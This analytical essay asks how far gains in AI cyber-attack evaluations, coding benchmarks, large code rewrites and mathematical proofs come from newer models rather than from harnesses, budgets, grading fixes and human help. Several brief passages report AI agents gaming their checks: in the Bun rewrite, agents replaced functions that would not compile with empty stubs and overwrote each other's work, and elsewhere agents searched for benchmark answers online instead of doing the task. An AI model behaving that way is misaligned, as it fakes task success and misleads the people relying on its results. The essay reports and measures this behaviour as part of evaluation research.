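AISI tests longer attacks on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, with ten attempts per model and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If both models used the same harness, switching to Mythos Preview added about six steps on average at that budget.

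Models also kept making progress as AISI raised the token budget, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that progress levels off early for GPT-4o, a much older model, but climbs steeply past a million tokens for the newest models.

AISI's shorter security tasks allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of gain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The effect of a larger budget comes from the AISI figures on time horizons given earlier:

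| What changes | What stays fixed | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| A year of new models | 2.5 million tokens per task | About 6-fold |
| 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | The leading models | About 7-fold, from 2 hours to 14 |

Raising the budget 20-fold improved results about as much as 13 months of new models did. This comparison is approximate because the two estimates come from separate analyses and may use different tasks. Even so, someone who compared last year's model on a small budget with this year's on a large one could easily credit the new model with the whole gain when half of it came from the larger budget.

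A single attempt with the larger budget is not very expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so further gains quickly become expensive.

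To use 50 million tokens, the models needed a harness that could condense their history as it grew. AISI says it couldn't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. But in the same type of harness, newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, which is fairly good evidence that the ability to use extra effort depends partly on the model.

A model's name doesn't always identify the version AISI tested. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested first. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

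Newer models haven't improved on every range. In AISI's tests, as reported by Anthropic, an early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. But neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 finished Cooling Tower, and both completed fewer steps there on average than Mythos Preview. On Doing Life, a newer range with some basic defences, Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but its average was the lowest of the three.

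All these ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company network, because the agent starts with access to the test network and nobody responds if it sets off an alarm. The results are better evidence of how the models differ under these conditions than of what any of them could do to a real target.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

The result of a single test can depend on a few bugs or one network. To get a broader picture, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly tests of exploiting flaws, into one index. The index uses a version of the item response method described earlier, which puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI then fits a straight line to the leading models' scores since early 2025 and measures how many months ahead of the line each new model is.

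The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Its score was what the trend would have predicted for November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't mean that the models are equally good, because they are compared with the same trend line and share some tests, so part of the error is common to both.

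As a measure of progress in security skills, the index is useful. It is much weaker as a controlled comparison of models, because Epoch AI had to collect most of the scores from other people's reports. The settings vary widely:

| Test | How Epoch AI's score counts success |
|---|---|
| AISI's ranges | Average progress with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o |
| ExploitBench | The better of the runs with and without reminders, for each flaw |
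| SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's test on smart contracts | At least one success in 8 attempts |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | At least one success in 16 attempts |

With 16 attempts allowed, a model with a 10% chance per attempt would score 81%. This needn't bias the index if every model takes a given test in the same way, because the method would treat the 16-attempt version as an easier test. Bias arises when conditions change between one model's result and the next. The line also reflects any improvements testers have made to harnesses and budgets since early 2025, so being ahead of it doesn't show how much the network itself contributed.

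CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from descriptions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reports scores of 83% for Mythos and 67% for Opus 4.6, a 16-point lead. Epoch AI later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, following a note in the card for Opus 4.7. If Mythos's score stayed the same, its lead would shrink to 9 points without any change to either model.

Comparing scores from different documents can mislead, as results on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated operations from Irregular, show. Epoch AI took a score of 36.7% for Mythos 5 from Anthropic's launch announcement. In the later card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on nine of the challenges, with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 33.7% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 leads by 13 points in that card, but would appear to lead by only 3 if its earlier score were used instead.

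Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to the maximum, add another difficulty. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, an older benchmark, in every attempt. Such a test can show that a model is able to solve the test's hardest tasks, but not how much harder a task it could solve. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index comes from big jumps on four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's ranges. The size of the seven-month lead therefore depends heavily on which hard tests existed by June 2026.

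Some of the disagreement about whether Mythos was a real advance comes from the two versions of Mythos Preview mentioned earlier. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 105 runs, in which case GPT-5.5 succeeded in only three more runs than Mythos Preview. That result shows no lead for Mythos, but the April version's results on harder tests show a large one.

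### The newest models reach the ceiling

Like Cybench, the Firefox test can now measure little further improvement, because Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in just over half of its runs, so that test can still measure further gains.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test also tries to measure discovery. Models must find and exploit a flaw in patched versions of open-source programs without hints. The test has about 830 starting points from 228 projects. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of them, Mythos 5 on 80.0%, and Mythos 5.1 on 78.7%. But the number of complete exploits rose from 4 with Opus 5 to 13 with Mythos 5 and 17 with Mythos 5.1.

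Discovery may have stopped improving, or the models may already be finding nearly all the flaws within reach. The test can't show which, because nobody knows how many of the patched programs still contain a flaw. The reported scores for Opus 4.8 also conflict. Epoch AI cites 61.5% from the Mythos 5 card, whereas Anthropic gives 38.5% in the Opus 5 card. The two add up to exactly 100%, so one is probably the failure rate.

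Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test uses flaws that are already on record, so the total number is known. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 14.4% more of them than Mythos 5.1 and 10.2% more than Opus 5.5. These figures imply that Opus 5.5 was already slightly ahead of Mythos 5.1. The gains are modest compared with the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the Firefox test, but the two tests measure different skills on different scales.

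The software around these networks also affects what customers can do with them. Anthropic sells the network behind Mythos 5.1 to the general public as Fable 5.1, with filters that detect security work. On most interfaces, requests that trigger the filters go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 about equal to Opus 4.8 on security tasks. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98% of attempts, compared with about 9% for Opus 4.8.

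## How much have coding models improved with the harness held fixed?

When testers have run several generations of coding models in the same harness, the newer models have usually done much better. But the size of the gain can depend heavily on the harness. Some of the gain may also come from test problems that a model saw in training, and changing the harness or budget can't correct for that.

### Successive models in one small harness

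Several models have been tested on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems described earlier, with the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 52.8% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, solved 76.8% in nominally the same harness, so the share of unsolved problems halved.

Results that Hu and colleagues collected from the benchmark's leaderboard make it possible to work out what one step in this series was worth in four different harnesses:

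| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 12.1 points |
| "Tools" | 63.2% | 72.4% | 9.2 points |
| SWE-agent | 62.4% | 69.0% | 6.6 points |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 70.4% | 4.0 points |

The 8-point difference between the largest and smallest gains may be partly chance, since its margin of error is about 8 points if the runs were independent. Any real difference reflects the shrinking harness advantage described earlier. A minimal harness is good for tracking models over time, but it can show larger gains than a team already using OpenHands would get from upgrading to a new model.

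Models can differ in effort even when the harness is held fixed. In their own tests on 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues gave every model the same limit of 250 steps. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 used an average of about 104,000 input tokens per problem, while its successor DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 1.86 million, about 18 times as many. In OpenCode, both used about 1.2 million, so only that comparison is roughly matched for input tokens. Newer models don't always use more, though. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-Plus used three times as many input tokens as the later and stronger Qwen3.7-Max.

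For more recent models, the data company Snorkel AI publishes a benchmark of 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints, that also measures how bloated the code becomes. Three of its entries use OpenAI models in Codex:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, XHigh effort | GPT-6 Astra, XHigh effort | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints solved, strictest measure | 14.3% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
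| Cost per checkpoint | $3.84 | $3.87 | $1.33 |
| Erosion (code bloat) | 0.658 | 0.559 | 0.701 |
| Verbosity | 0.376 | 0.158 | 0.229 |

At the same effort setting and nearly the same cost, GPT-6 Astra solved only four more checkpoints than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could easily be chance. It did slightly worse on two looser measures of success. The clearer improvements were in verbosity, which fell by more than half, and in cost. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score for about a third of the money. The three entries used three different versions of Codex, so even this harness was not quite fixed.

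### Problems that a model has already seen

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

The problems come from public software projects, where anyone can read both the bug report and the code that fixed it. A model's training data may therefore include the answers. This is more likely for newer models, because their training data usually runs to a later date and may include more copies and discussions of the benchmark.

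Suppose an old model solves 300 of 500 problems. A new model is equally skilled, but it memorised the fixes for 100 of the 500 problems during training. It would have solved 60 of those 100 anyway, so it gains 40 and scores 68% instead of 60%. The 8-point gain could appear in every harness and at every budget, and a crossed experiment would correctly attribute it to the model, since the memorised fixes are stored in the network. But the gain would disappear when a firm used the model on private code.

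The best check is to compare the two models on problems that were unpublished when both were trained. If the new model's lead is much smaller there, contamination is a likely reason. Practice on the same kind of problem is harder to classify. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would teach a real skill but might make general coding progress look faster than it is.

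An agent can also look up answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of doing the task. A harness can prevent this by blocking the site, but it can't remove answers the model saw in training.

Faulty tests, by contrast, usually lower scores. A test that rejects some correct solutions limits how high a model can legitimately score, and the strongest models reach that limit first. A benchmark with both problems can therefore exaggerate a new model's improvement on some tasks and hide it on others.

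### CORE-Bench

Faulty grading, a new harness and a new model all affected results on CORE-Bench Hard in late 2025. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results by giving it the paper's code and data and asking questions about those results. Sayash Kapoor, who helps run the leaderboard, describes the episode in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

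The leaderboard's team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, where it scored 42%, lower than the older Opus 4.1's 51% in the same harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, and it scored 78%.

Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. The benchmark's creators had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions were also vague enough to have more than one valid answer. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks, marked them correct, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left.

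The best score rose from 51% before Opus 4.5 to 95% with it, but about 18 of those 44 points came from correcting the grading. The two scores aren't comparable because the leaderboard shows a corrected score only for Opus 4.5. If the same corrections had given Opus 4.1 all eight tasks, its score would have been about 70%.

The other 27 points came from changing both the model and the harness. The original scores for four Claude models, in order of release, show how much the two depended on each other:

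| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowers the score by 9 points in CORE-Agent and raises it by 36 in Claude Code, so even the direction of the change depends on the harness. Similarly, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowers the score by 9 points with Opus 4.1 and raises it by 36 with Opus 4.5. The interaction, which is the difference between the model upgrade's effects in the two harnesses, is about 44 points. That is larger than the gain from changing both model and harness. Each combination of model and harness was run once on 45 tasks, so the 9-point losses could be chance, but the interaction is well outside its margin of error of about 28 points.

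Greater spending doesn't explain the jump. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Opus 4.5 cost $169 to test in CORE-Agent and $87 in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 cost $332 in Claude Code, but its tokens were three times as expensive. At Opus 4.5's prices, Opus 4.1's run would have cost about $111, so the newer model probably used somewhat fewer tokens while getting far more tasks right.

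Kapoor offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The table gives only limited support to the first explanation. Claude Code already had a 13-point advantage with Sonnet 4, so that model was also suited to it. The advantage grew to 18 points with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of just two tasks. Rerunning Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test the second explanation directly.

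The leaderboard's designers had assumed they could compare any models fairly by running them in a standard harness. Kapoor now doubts this and is considering matching harnesses to models, despite the drawbacks described earlier.

### Two rewrites of about 800,000 lines

Large field results don't include even this limited comparison. Two from 2026 involve translating an existing program into Rust, a programming language whose compiler catches many memory errors.

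In May, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig. GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, which was written in TypeScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives a detailed account of the Bun project, and Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, examines GitHub's:

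| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, for much of the work | "A team of agents", in GitHub's announcement |
| Harness | About 50 workflows in Claude Code, with up to 64 copies of Claude at once | GitHub Copilot |
| Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Token cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
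| People | One engineer | One engineer led the work; teammates built connecting software and reviewed the work |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

Sumner planned the work with Claude for about three hours, then tried the plan on three of the 1,448 files. In the main run, one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and the failing tests. Bun's tests contain more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could use them to check whether the translation behaved like the original.

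Parts of this success clearly came from outside the model. Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began overwriting one another's work with version-control commands. Later, when Sumner's workflow told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones. Both problems stopped when Sumner changed the instructions, without changing the model. Sumner also says that without Claude Code's workflows, he would have had to write a new harness. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing whether it will work.

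Sumner doesn't report trying an older model on the same job. Sumner compares the project only with a hypothetical rewrite by hand, and says the realistic alternative was not to do the rewrite at all. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the tests are a fairly objective measure of the result. They missed some errors, and Bun's team later fixed 19 known regressions. The project is good evidence that Fable 5, Claude Code and an expert could do this job in May 2026, but little evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could have done it with the same workflows, perhaps for twice the money.

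GitHub's estimate has the same limitation. Stephen Toub, who led the port and wrote *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), compares it with what a team would have needed "before agents" (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). This compares working with agents to working without them, so it doesn't show how much a new model improves on an old one. The harness was probably changing too, because the program being ported was Copilot's own harness, and the rest of the team kept adding features to it during the port.

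The choice of schedule could also account for much of the difference in speed between the two projects, so the comparison doesn't show that Bun's model was nine times as fast. Sumner replaced everything at once and ran dozens of agents in parallel. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub replaced the old code piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, and continued to release new versions.

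Bun would be a good subject for a controlled test. At one point in the project, 972 test files were failing. A tester could restore the code from that point, give Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 the same workflows and budget, and count how many of the failing files each model got to pass. Both models predate the finished translation, but later models might have been trained on it, so the test would become less useful with each new generation.

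### Developers who won't work without AI

METR tries to measure practical value more directly through experiments on software developers. Experienced open-source developers list tasks they intend to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

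METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

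METR randomised access to AI, not the choice of model, so even perfect results from its two experiments would measure the combined change in models, harnesses and habits. By the second experiment, more developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some had changed which tasks they attempted to suit the tools. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter therefore can't be attributed to better models alone, though METR's *Progress Report* (2026) comes close to doing so when it says the new data suggests that "more recent AI models cause material acceleration".

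The results were flawed because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without it.

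If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, an experiment will underestimate the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but doesn't help with the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the experiment includes only 70 tasks and measures a saving of 7%. As models improve, developers may withhold more tasks, so the measured benefit could stay flat or fall while the true benefit grows.

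Developers often did something else while an agent worked, and some ran several agents at once, so it also became harder to determine how much time they spent on each task. Some developers said the quality of their code differed depending on whether they could use AI.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its new estimates are probably too low. But it calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. That seems right, since the withheld tasks are the ones where AI would have helped most. METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. METR (2026) has since also tried a survey, though it warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

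An experiment to isolate the model's effect could avoid some of these difficulties by letting developers use AI on every task. METR could give them all the same harness and randomly assign each task to last year's model or this year's. Developers might still hold back a few tasks to avoid doing them with the old model, but far fewer than if they risked having no AI.

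## How much of AI's progress in mathematics belongs to the model?

Software such as Lean can check a mathematical proof line by line, which leaves much less room to argue about whether a result counts than with a security flaw. But a correct proof can come from a better model, a better harness, ten thousand agents working at once, or a mathematician's suggestion about where to look.

### An Olympiad with the model held fixed

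The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems that each require a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, took Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it was and built a harness that makes it check and revise its own work:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
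3. Given a different prompt, it grades the solution and lists errors and gaps.
4. Optionally, it goes through the list and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution, and the harness returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps failing.

The baseline comes from MathArena, which tests models on new competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked its best one for people to grade. Huang and Yang later ran two other models in the same harness:

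| Model | Best of 32 | Check-and-revise harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% |

In the harness, all three models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Five out of six is 83.3%, so the reported 85.7% may include a mark for partial work. Going from Gemini at baseline to GPT-5 in the harness gains 54 points, and the change of model accounts for at most 6.5 of them, whether it comes before or after adding the harness. But the contest was a poor test of the difference between models, because no problem separated the three in the harness.

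Some of the gain comes from extra computing. Gemini can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always ran out on the first step, so the second step helps partly by giving it more tokens. An accepted solution needs at least seven calls: one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it. Seven calls can use up to about 230,000 thinking tokens, while the baseline's 32 separate solutions, with the same limit, could use over a million. A smooth run could therefore use fewer tokens than the baseline. But most runs probably needed several rounds of revision, and Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure an unstated number of times to get correct solutions. Their main text gives no total, so the split between better design and greater effort is unknown.

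Human advice also substituted for computing. Huang and Yang initially told Gemini to try induction on the first problem and analytic geometry on the second. When they later removed these hints without changing the code, Gemini still solved both problems but used more computing.

The best evidence that the harness helps comes from a university contest held after Huang and Yang published their code. MathArena itself ran the code with Gemini, raising the model's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. That would have moved Gemini from 92nd place to third among the 434 human participants.

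### Two FrontierMath scores for o3

A similar gap had already caused a public argument. In December 2024, OpenAI said its new model o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems. Gülen (2025) reports that the released model solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April.

There are four possible causes, and more than one may apply. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more compute or a different set of problems (180 rather than 290). The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview, as saying that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, with smaller compute settings.

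More computing probably explains much of the gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and Epoch AI's. OpenAI's research chief said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI's results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, with 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch AI, so a last-minute change to o3 can't be the only cause.

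Contamination was another worry. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and could see all but 50 of them, with solutions. A later result is mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 hardest problems over two runs. Five were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, and three were among the 28 that it had. If answers had leaked, one would expect a higher success rate on the problems OpenAI had seen.

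In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens as before. Gemini 3 Pro, released just afterwards, scored 38% on the same 290 problems, but the rise from o3's 10% reflects both a better model and more tokens. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the 338 that remain. Every model now gets the same prompt and up to a million tokens per problem, but scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

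### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", reaching unlimited speeds in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work:

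- On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. They used an unreleased model, still in training, that was "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra.
- Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and proved that blowup can occur there without an outside force.
- OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
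- During the run, it switched the agents to a further trained version of the model.
- It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
- About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it.

Even the model did not stay fixed, so nobody can say from this account whether the first version would have finished the proof.

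The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each. A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed about a century to write that much. If most of that work was necessary, the result was possible in four days only because so many agents worked at once. OpenAI mentions groups of different sizes but doesn't report how the smaller ones did, so 1,000 agents might have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at "millions of dollars".

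Lean's contribution is easier to identify. The agents already had their proof when the Lean work began, so Lean only confirmed the result. An older model translated the proof into Lean, a small sign that not every part of the project required the new model.

People chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when to pool their ideas. The proof may also depend on earlier mathematics by other people. Most experts had studied the equations without an outside force, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that adding one might be a way to produce a blowup. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their approach about a year earlier with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. In August 2026, with help from language models, they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

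Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about this unpublished work had reached the company. Buckmaster also thinks that a model given only the problem statement would not turn to an outside force within a few days, but makes no accusation and doesn't claim to know how OpenAI's model found its proof. OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies having seen their work. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts to OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

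The agents could have reached the method without any private information. The official statement of the problem includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI gave these versions to separate groups of agents. The agents could also search a saved copy of the internet that presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. But OpenAI says the rumour prompted it to try these problems that week. A model comparison should count the rumour's influence as part of the workflow, regardless of who is right about the rest of the dispute.

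Ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

### What an earlier model might have done

The missing comparison is a run of GPT-6 Astra with 10,000 agents, 88 hours and the same instructions. If Astra also found a proof, the new model would not have been essential. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model with a 30% chance of success fails most of the time. The tester would also have to decide whether to give Astra the Euler proof. Including it would give Astra a result that the newer model had discovered, but leaving it out would make the task longer.

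Starting with the Euler problem would take less computing time. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is 5,000 agent-hours, while the Navier–Stokes run used up to 880,000, so twenty attempts with Astra would take about a ninth as much. If all twenty failed, Astra's chance of success per attempt would probably be below 14%. The new model would also need repeated runs, since it has only one recorded success. Astra existed before the proofs were public, but its agents would need a copy of the internet from before September so that they couldn't look up the proofs.

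*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, comes closer to a fair comparison of models. They chose 68 open conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five models one attempt at each, with the same harness and the same limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) resolved none.

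OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. To keep the budgets matched, Adamczewski and Bloom discarded a third solution that had cost $405.

They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness:

| Conjecture | Attempts in which Astra resolved it | Cost of each success |
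|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The main test produced two results for roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together produced five for over $220,000. The extra effort clearly helped, but mostly with a few conjectures at the edge of Astra's ability, and it made no difference to the great majority.

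The evidence about the four older models is weaker because each attempted the two conjectures only once, while Astra resolves both every time. A model with a 50% chance of resolving each conjecture would fail on both a quarter of the time. Four such models would all fail on both only 0.4% of the time, so Astra is almost certainly better on these conjectures than the four are as a group. Ten more attempts at each conjecture by GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at most $6,000 and would show whether it can occasionally resolve them.

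Repeating an older model's attempts may not be enough. After 32 separate runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 50%. But a large group of agents that share partial results might solve problems that no number of separate runs would. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes.

### One session on another task

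A result from October 2026 needed far less effort. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points takes about $n^3$. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and many theorems relied on the assumption that it was impossible. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The savings are too small to matter in practice, but they refute both assumptions.

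An employee asked an unreleased Anthropic model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it found the algorithm instead, in one session of 16 million output tokens with no further human input. The Navier–Stokes agents used about 8,000 times as many tokens in total, but the average agent used slightly fewer than this session did. Scale therefore can't be the main explanation for this success.

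The algorithm builds on older human work. It modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method of multiplying matrices, which uses an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. It also relies on reductions (ways of converting one problem into another) that researchers had designed to show that problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. They knew the ingredients, so the fact that the model found a combination that worked is good evidence of its ability. They then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, worked out further consequences and wrote the paper, and an Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean.

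Google DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture involved a mathematician much earlier. The conjecture, from number theory, predicts the statistics of class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) reports that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

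| | Navier–Stokes | 3SUM and shortest paths | Cohen–Lenstra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased OpenAI model, updated during the run | Unreleased Anthropic model | Internal version of Gemini 4 |
| Agents | About 10,000 | One session | A team |
| People during the search | Chose problems, moved agents, pooled ideas | Set a different task, then gave no input | A mathematician guided the agents |
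| Computer check | Lean proof of the result | Lean proofs of the main results | Check of the main theorems |

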